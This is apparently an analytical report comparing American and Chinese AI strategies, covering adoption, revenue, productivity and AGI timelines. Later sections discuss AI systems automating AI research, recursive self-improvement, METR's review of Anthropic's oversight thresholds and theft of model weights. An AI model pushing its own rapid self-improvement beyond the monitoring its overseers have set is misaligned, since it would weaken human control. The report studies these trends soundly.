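In early 2024, the Census Bureau found that only about 5 percent of American businesses used AI, compared with 65 percent in the poll. The bureau's narrower question explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who answered. The Census sample includes many small firms, such as hairdressers and roofers, while the poll reached managers at organisations likely to have a technology budget. The share of all Chinese businesses using AI must therefore also have been far below the poll's 83 percent,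 though nobody can say how far. The 18-point gap between the two countries is slightly better evidence, since the pollsters asked the same question in both, but Chinese managers may also have been more inclined to say yes.

Sales are another rough measure of AI use. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarises an Epoch AI report on how Chinese AI companies make money. ByteDance's cloud business handled 49.5 percent of the tokens that large models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, and it earned about $221 million from selling access to models. If its competitors charged similar prices, the whole market came to roughly $450 million, which is tiny for an economy of China's size. ByteDance has since raised its 2026 target to $4 billion, 18 times what it earned in 2025, which suggests that Chinese businesses are now buying much more of this kind of AI.

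Cloud sales leave out companies that run a model on their own computers. These private installations brought in 73.7 percent of Zhipu's revenue in 2025. Its customers include government bodies, state-owned companies and banks, and it worked with a city investment group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges. By the first half of 2026, the share had fallen to 13.5 percent. Sales of standard cloud access were growing quickly, but Zhipu had also chosen to cut back on custom work, because the cost of delivering and maintaining each project doesn't fall much as the number of projects grows. This is close to Ding's point, since fitting AI into an organisation takes skilled people, whom a company can't copy as it copies a model.

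### How many people use it

China's official internet statistics body, CNNIC, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, almost twice the population of the United States. However, the share of the population using it seems to be lower in China than in the United States.

| Source and date | Who counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC, December 2025 | Users of generative AI, as a share of the whole population | 43% | – |
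| Bick, Blandin and Deming, August 2025 | People aged 18 to 64 who say they use generative AI | – | 55% |
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | Adults who have ever used ChatGPT | – | 34% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Working-age people who used generative AI, estimated | 16% | 28% |

The first two rows differ in age range as well as method. CNNIC divides by the whole population, including young children and the elderly, so a figure for Chinese people aged 18 to 64 would be higher than 43 percent and might be close to the American 55 percent. All four sources are also about a year old or more, which is a long time given how fast AI use is growing.

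Only Microsoft applies one method to both countries, but its Chinese figure looks much too low. It estimates that 16 percent of China's working-age population uses AI, which is roughly 155 million people, or about a quarter of CNNIC's count for the same period. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences between countries. But most Chinese people use AI through Chinese phone apps, on which Microsoft presumably has no data. In 2026 ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had about 380 million monthly users, according to QuestMobile data reported by 张. Alibaba's Qwen app had about 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These figures can't be added together because many people use more than one app.

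The official count could instead be too high, depending on who counts as a user. The newsletter asiabits reports that 287 million people in China used standalone AI apps in one month, while 706 million used AI features inside other apps. These figures evidently predate Doubao's recent growth. Some users of built-in features may not notice they are using AI, such as shoppers whose app summarizes reviews. The State Council's 70 percent target also depends on how a user is defined.

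How often people use AI also matters. Asia Society, which argues that China leads in deployment, reports that Doubao passed 100 million daily users. Comparing that with its later monthly total suggests that about a quarter of its users are active on a given day, though the dates don't match exactly. ChatGPT's reported figure, about 900 million users worldwide, is weekly, so it can't be fairly ranked against Doubao's daily or monthly figures.

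### Chinese models abroad

American models have most of the world's chatbot users, while Chinese models are very popular with programmers. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a RAND analysis, used website traffic in 135 countries to see which chatbots people visit. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but fell to no more than 7 percent by August 2025, when American models had about 93 percent.

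Monthly visits to the main chatbot sites rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when Chinese sites had 7 percent of the total, or perhaps 570 million visits. Chinese models had more than a fifth of the market in 11 countries, and did best in developing countries and those with close ties to China. Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price had much effect, because most people use the free version of either. They also doubt that China's more active AI diplomacy influences what ordinary people choose.

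Website traffic leaves out use through phone apps, programs that call a model directly, and copies of open-weight models that others run on their own computers. Chinese models spread mainly in the last two ways. For example, a bank in Jakarta could use Qwen to answer its customers without adding any visits to Alibaba's website.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, covers some of the usage missing from the traffic data. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. By September, open-weight models from all countries handled more than 70 percent, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*.

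However, a model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. If the Chinese models on OpenRouter cost a tenth as much per token as all the others, the ratio Asia Society gives for leading models, their 66 percent of the tokens would account for only 16 percent of the spending. Models that write longer answers also use more tokens for the same job. And companies that rely heavily on Claude or GPT often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and that use doesn't appear on OpenRouter.

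Download counts are even larger and harder to interpret. Asia Society reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models. But one company's servers can download the same model hundreds of times, and a student who tries a model once adds as much to the total as a hospital that installs it permanently.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for better evidence of AI use in software projects, scientific papers and patents. Chinese and American developers took up open models, including Chinese ones, at similar rates just after release, though American interest levelled off sooner. Researchers in both countries, including those at American companies, worked with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. But American patents, which often mention ChatGPT, Claude or Meta's Llama, hardly ever mention the Chinese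 models Qwen or DeepSeek.

Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and purchasing rules discourage American companies from admitting in a patent that they use Chinese models. Companies may also actually avoid these models in products they want to protect. At least one American company has used a Chinese model without initially saying so. Asia Society reports that Cursor said it had trained its own programming model, Composer 2, which turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is, but Chinese models can reach American customers under another name.

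The same paper links the growth of open models to American chip controls. Around major US policy announcements, developers made more copies of language-model software to work on, and the increase was about 12 times as large for projects associated with China as for those associated with the United States. Even for the Chinese projects, the increase was small, at roughly one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and the timing alone can't prove that the controls caused it.

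### Revenue

Epoch AI found that six Chinese companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The figures behind this finding, as 张 reports them, are below. They are annualised, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue is scaled up to a year.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
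| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reaches nearly the same result. It estimates annual recurring revenue of $10.7 billion for the same six Chinese developers plus Kuaishou, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The two estimates may not be independent, since their figures for ByteDance and Alibaba are identical and could come from the same company statements or news reports.

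Annualised revenue overstates what fast-growing companies actually earn in a year. Zhipu's rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Because it was earning about $6 million a month at the start of the year, its actual revenue for 2026 will be well below $1.6 billion. Rhodium itself warns that the measure has limits (Expansión, *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos*, 2026). The American companies have also been growing quickly. Epoch AI puts their combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

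The numbers for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models. Alibaba's revenue from all its AI-related products was $1.8 billion in the second quarter, or about $7.3 billion a year. Using that figure instead of $2.4 billion raises the Chinese total to about 15 percent of the American one. But the American total excludes Google and Microsoft, so a full count might not narrow the gap.

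American and Chinese developers could also be selling similar amounts of work despite the tenfold gap in revenue, because Chinese models are priced lower. Expansión gives prices from Artificial Analysis of $0.04 to $0.50 per task for Chinese models, $2 to $4 for Claude and $1 to $2 for OpenAI's best models. At the middle of each range, the two American companies' revenue would pay for about 48 billion tasks and the six Chinese companies' revenue for about 41 billion. The Chinese figure would be 22 billion at the highest Chinese price and 275 billion at the lowest. None of these is a real estimate of work done, because much of the revenue comes from subscriptions.

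Open weights widen the gap between how much a model is used and how much its developer earns from it. Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half its normal price on 26 August 2026 and published the weights the same day. Other companies began selling it within hours, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Total use of the model grew by 17 percent in 20 days, while Zhipu's share fell from 88 percent to 22 percent. The model was a success by measures of diffusion, even though Zhipu's own traffic fell by about 70 percent.

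Epoch estimates that DeepSeek gets only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. If that applied to all of its $1 billion in yearly revenue, customers would be spending more than $12 billion a year on DeepSeek models. That seems too high, so the estimate probably covers only part of the market. Developers are trying to collect more of what customers spend on their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement, and Amazon has agreed to share revenue from Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Licence terms could be hard to enforce, since it isn't settled in American law whether anyone can own the copyright in a model's weights.

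The share of Chinese users who pay for AI apps doesn't look unusual, though people sometimes attribute the revenue gap to Chinese users' unwillingness to pay for software. About 6 percent of the users of MiniMax's apps were paying in the first nine months of 2025, and about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid that year. MiniMax has many customers abroad, so its figure is an imperfect measure of the Chinese market. Prices differ more than the share of users who pay. Zhipu's chatbot subscription costs about 79 yuan ($11) a month and the cheapest plan for MiniMax's video generator costs about 55 yuan, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

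China's emphasis on applications does not seem to have given it a commercial lead in AI apps, even allowing for gaps in the data. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) reports a ranking of the 100 AI apps from private companies with the highest recurring revenue in August 2025. Four of the developers were Chinese, and they earned 1.2 percent of the total revenue. The ranking leaves out listed companies such as Alibaba, and it doesn't count AI features that companies give away to keep people using their main apps.

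These revenue figures don't measure use inside any one country, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell worldwide and, according to Asia Society, MiniMax gets roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling model access abroad.

### Whether AI has made people more productive

Researchers have run good experiments on AI's effect on productivity in both countries, but these cover particular jobs and mostly use models that are now old. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, gave some of its programmers an AI assistant in September 2023. Economists working with the Bank for International Settlements found that these programmers produced over 50 percent more code than similar colleagues without the assistant, though the gain was statistically significant only for junior staff. In a study of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, access to an AI assistant raised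 the number of completed tasks by 26 percent.

A programmer can write 50 percent more code without finishing 50 percent more work, particularly if the assistant produces wordy code. The studies also used different tools and compared different kinds of staff, so their results don't show that AI helps Chinese programmers twice as much.

Online retail provides cleaner evidence. Fang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), ran randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024, adding generative AI to seven parts of the business. The increase in sales ranged from zero to 16.3 percent. Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the extra sales made the platform more productive, though they may not have raised productivity in the wider economy, since some customers would otherwise have bought from another shop.

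The best figures for a whole economy are American and much smaller. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked workers how much time generative AI saved them, and estimated that it saved 1.6 percent of all working hours in 2025. They calculated that this could have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT came out. The productivity estimate relies on workers' own guesses and assumes they used the saved time to do more work. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of Chinese workers.

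Output can be a misleading measure of how widely AI is used, as China's micro-drama industry shows. Studios released about 128,000 of these very short serials, which people watch on their phones, in the first quarter of 2026, and AI generated more than 95 percent of them. Studios released about 33,000 in all of 2025, so the annual rate rose roughly fifteenfold. But viewers don't have fifteen times as many hours to watch them, and the studios now pay ByteDance as much as 120 million yuan a day for advertisements to promote their serials.

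## Which strategy would bring advanced AI sooner

On present evidence, the American emphasis on frontier models is more likely to produce advanced AI first, though its lead may be only 7 to 13 months. That lead could grow much longer if AI speeds up AI research in America alone, and it could disappear if today's methods stop producing better models. China's emphasis on applications looks more useful for putting advanced AI to work once it exists.

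Most disagreements about timing come down to four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More compute keeps yielding more capable models. American laboratories have far more of it than Chinese ones. | America gets there first. |
| Automated research | AI can do a growing share of the work of improving AI. The laboratory with the best models and most chips benefits first. | A short American lead becomes a long one. |
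| Physical experience | Models trained mostly on text will stop improving before they reach general intelligence. Machines that act in the world can supply what is missing, and China has more of them. | China gets there first. |
| Use | Wide use brings in money and data for the next model. Building on advanced AI takes factories, suppliers and customers. | The country that spreads AI fastest gains most, and may get better models too. |

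### Whether more compute keeps working

Anthropic makes the strongest version of the compute argument, that most past gains in AI capability came simply from using more compute. It has an interest in that conclusion, but few people in the industry would dispute that compute matters a great deal.

The American advantage gives a shorter lead than its size suggests. At the Institute for Progress's rate, a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of 13 months, and doubling that lead would take a 256-fold advantage.

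New methods also improve frontier models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A laboratory that is short of chips but finds the next such method could gain a lot on its rivals, at least until they copy it.

Reinforcement learning also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. A laboratory that uses 1 percent of its compute for a new kind of training can increase that share tenfold without buying more chips. Once the new training uses half the compute, it can grow little faster than the laboratory's total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It measured progress by the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete. That length had been growing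 about 3.3-fold a year, and its growth had sped up to around tenfold a year.

The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, although SemiAnalysis projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would already be spending more than half their compute on post-training by then. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions may not be strictly comparable, but neither suggests that scaling has stalled.

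CSIS points out that American AI spending depends on investors who expect enormous gains from the technology. Excluding information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. If investors lost confidence, the United States, the largest spender, might have to cut back even if adding compute still improved AI models.

### AI that does AI research

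Much AI research is programming. A researcher writes code for an experiment, starts a training run, watches it for faults and works out what the result means. If an AI agent does some of this, the laboratory can run experiments faster, and the next model may do this work better. Recursive self-improvement is the full version of this loop, in which AI systems build their own improved successors.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In a November follow-up with the same title, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent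 for tasks of four to eight hours. So although the system can do some tasks that would take a person days, it still couldn't finish most two-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work.

| Task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
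| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. That could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind their latest models, though one who worked on pre-training said the company's programming agent had contributed key insights. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement, the first of its public models to get that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

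These figures measure how much work agents do, but the argument depends on whether models are improving faster as a result. The best available evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that staff spent examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

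There are good reasons not to treat the doubling as established:

- METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
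- The result depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi, who finds the doubling believable, concedes that public models alone could show a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Anthropic's position has been more cautious than METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that one of its indicators implied 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*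 (2026), the reviewers thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Employees' impressions are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of the gain would be lost before it reached the models. Some of it probably is, because an agent can write an experiment in minutes and then wait a week for the chips to run it. People may also overestimate how much the tool helps. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey on AI tools at work reported a median threefold gain in speed but only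 a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of what they produced, and METR had doubts about even those numbers.

The American lead would lengthen only if Chinese laboratories also missed out on the speed-up. They would get some of it. Anthropic says they already use American models in their own research, and ChinaTalk thinks programming is the skill they have copied best. But Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, which Chinese laboratories could not rent or distil.

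Running agents is expensive, too. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. At that rate, 500 researchers would use $300 million worth over 250 working days, nearly a third of Moonshot's annualised revenue. Cheaper Chinese models would lower the bill, but running them would still take up scarce chips.

The argument that AI speeds up AI research has less evidence behind it than the other argument for an American lead, but it would matter more if it held. AI is clearly doing more AI research. This has probably sped up one company a great deal, but the industry as a whole hasn't visibly doubled its pace.

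### Robots as a route to general intelligence

The Chinese scientists who expect robots to lead to general intelligence point out that text is a second-hand record. A person who has read every book about bicycles still falls off the first time they ride one. If much of intelligence has to be learned through practice, as cycling does, a model trained on text will eventually run out of things to learn, while a robot will keep encountering new situations that test its predictions.

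A country with many robots would then have an advantage that chips couldn't easily replace. Ten thousand robots that each work ten hours a day collect more than eleven years of experience daily. An American laboratory with only a hundred such robots would need more than three months to collect as much, unless it could produce equally good experience in simulation.

The weak point is the premise that text-trained models will stall soon, since they have kept improving at least as fast as before. For now, progress in robotics seems to depend on better models, rather than the other way around. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a Harvard researcher who is otherwise impressed by China's strategy, says that text-trained models don't give humanoid robots what they need in a complex factory, where the robots must judge distances precisely and anticipate moving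 objects in real time. He discusses what would follow if engineers solved these problems in the next five to ten years (about 2031 to 2036).

An AI doesn't need physical skills to design better AI, so Chen's point that text isn't enough for robots doesn't show that the physical route would be faster. An AI could match or exceed human ability at research and most office work without any experience of physical tasks, and then help engineers with the robot models. The physical route would come first only if language models stopped improving before they reached that level, or if "general intelligence" had to include physical work.

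There is still no public evidence that learning from robots makes a model better at unrelated tasks, such as planning a chemistry experiment. Focusing on robots and self-driving vehicles is therefore a reasonable hedge for a country short of chips, but a poor reason to predict that China will develop advanced AI first.

### What wide use adds

If productivity gains from applications end up paying for better models, as CSIS thinks possible, diffusion is a slower way of buying compute.

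AI use brings in revenue that pays for more compute, and so far this loop runs faster in America. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (Todd, 2026) found that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Chinese developers have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to reinvest. The Chinese government could tax the money that factories save by using free open-weight models and buy chips with the proceeds, but only if suppliers would sell it enough of them.

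The industrial half of the argument, which concerns what happens after advanced AI exists, is stronger. Suppose that in 2029 an AI designs a better electric motor. A country with motor factories, trained technicians and magnet suppliers could be selling it within a year, while a country without them would have only the design. Chen gives the example of Tesla, which needed years of work in factories and with suppliers to mass-produce competitive cars, even with very good driving software. According to Ding's theory, a country also needs skilled people throughout its economy, and he thinks China is weak in this respect.

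Anthropic ranks having the most capable models above everything else, but it concedes that if China put nearly-as-good AI to use faster than democracies did, the advantages could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models. A seven-month lag in models would matter little to a manufacturer that needs three years to rebuild its production lines, but much more in hacking, where an attacker can use a new model the day it becomes available.

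### Forecasts with dates

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. The earliest date is September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model probably marked the onset of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (claim and definition both reported in Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Agents that fail at more than half of OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks don't obviously meet this definition.

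By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company set this target for its own product, but it met its previous target, an AI research intern, by its own measurements.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their individual dates for that milestone range from September 2027 to September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered ·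 week 47* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) give much later dates. In spring 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Evidence from Chinese researchers is limited and old. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 28 years among those who took their first degree in China and 76 among those who took it in America. More recently, at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

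| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
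| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Researchers educated in China, 2016 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | About 2044 |
| Researchers educated in America, 2016 | The same | About 2092 |

The early forecasts are unstable. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

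METR's report was the main reason for that last change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They don't yet know why the model was wrong, and they warn that the new calculations may contain errors. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 is closer to the truth, there is much less reason for the new dates.

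The late forecasts are also questionable, because the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A date between the two groups' forecasts seems more likely than either extreme, but that range is very wide.

### From an American date to a Chinese one

If an American company has an automated AI researcher in March 2028, as OpenAI intends, and Chinese developers stay seven months behind, the average measured lag, they would have one in October 2028. If they can no longer learn from American models and the lag is 13 months, they would have one in April 2029.

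| What happens | China's date, 7 months behind | China's date, 13 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| America doubles its pace from March 2027, China doesn't | October 2029 | April 2030 |
| Both double their pace from March 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 |
| China gets no new chips for a year | December 2028 | August 2029 |
| Progress stops in September 2027 | Level with America in April 2028, no automated researcher | Level with America in October 2028, no automated researcher |

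Acceleration can move China's date in either direction. At double pace, America does 24 months' worth of normal progress between March 2027 and March 2028. China starts seven months further back, so it has 31 months' worth to do. It finishes in October 2029 at its normal pace, or in June 2028 at double pace. If China speeds up only when its own models reach the level that let America speed up, seven months later, it repeats the American path and still arrives in October 2028. The argument about automated research therefore depends both on acceleration in America and on Chinese developers being unable to reproduce it on the same schedule.

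In the chip row, American compute grows 2.5-fold in a year while China's stays the same. The compute ratio between the two countries' leading laboratories rises from 16:1 to 40:1, which adds about four months to China's lag at the Institute for Progress's rate, or two if distillation still recovers half. The delay is modest because China's existing chips keep working, but it would grow with each further year.

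The damage from a cut-off would also depend on how well Chinese developers can use Huawei's chips. Chen says DeepSeek didn't train its V4 model on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Those reports fit better with DeepSeek's earlier failure to complete a training run on Huawei's chips.

In the last row, America never reaches the milestone by the current route, and a date for either country would be a guess about who finds the next method. The physical-experience argument is most relevant here, because a country with many robots and a habit of trying several approaches might have a better chance than it does today. A country with enough chips to run more experiments might also have a better chance.

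### What the dates leave out

Forecasts for a country usually assume that its AI developers won't pause, but they might. Amodei's call to slow down had support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive opposed it. If American companies paused for six months, their date in the example would move from March to September 2028. Chinese developers would then be only a month behind, unless their dependence on American models delayed them too.

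Theft could erase China's lag. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model's weights. With the weights, a Chinese laboratory could run the system almost immediately, though on fewer chips. With only the method, it would first have to train a model, which would take perhaps three months. In the example, a theft in March 2028 would bring China's date forward to that month if it included the weights, or to about June if it included only the method.

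An agreement between the two governments would change when both countries reach advanced AI, or prevent either from reaching it. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause first and governments to negotiate afterwards. An agreement could also limit the training of larger models while allowing everyday applications to spread, in which case China would have to give up less of its present strategy than America would.

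If a developer in either country published an advanced model's weights, it would hardly matter who built it. But Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have started to keep their best models closed, as the leading American laboratories do.

The public may also learn late that advanced AI has arrived, because a laboratory that built an automated researcher might use it for months before announcing it. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all more capable than any it sold.
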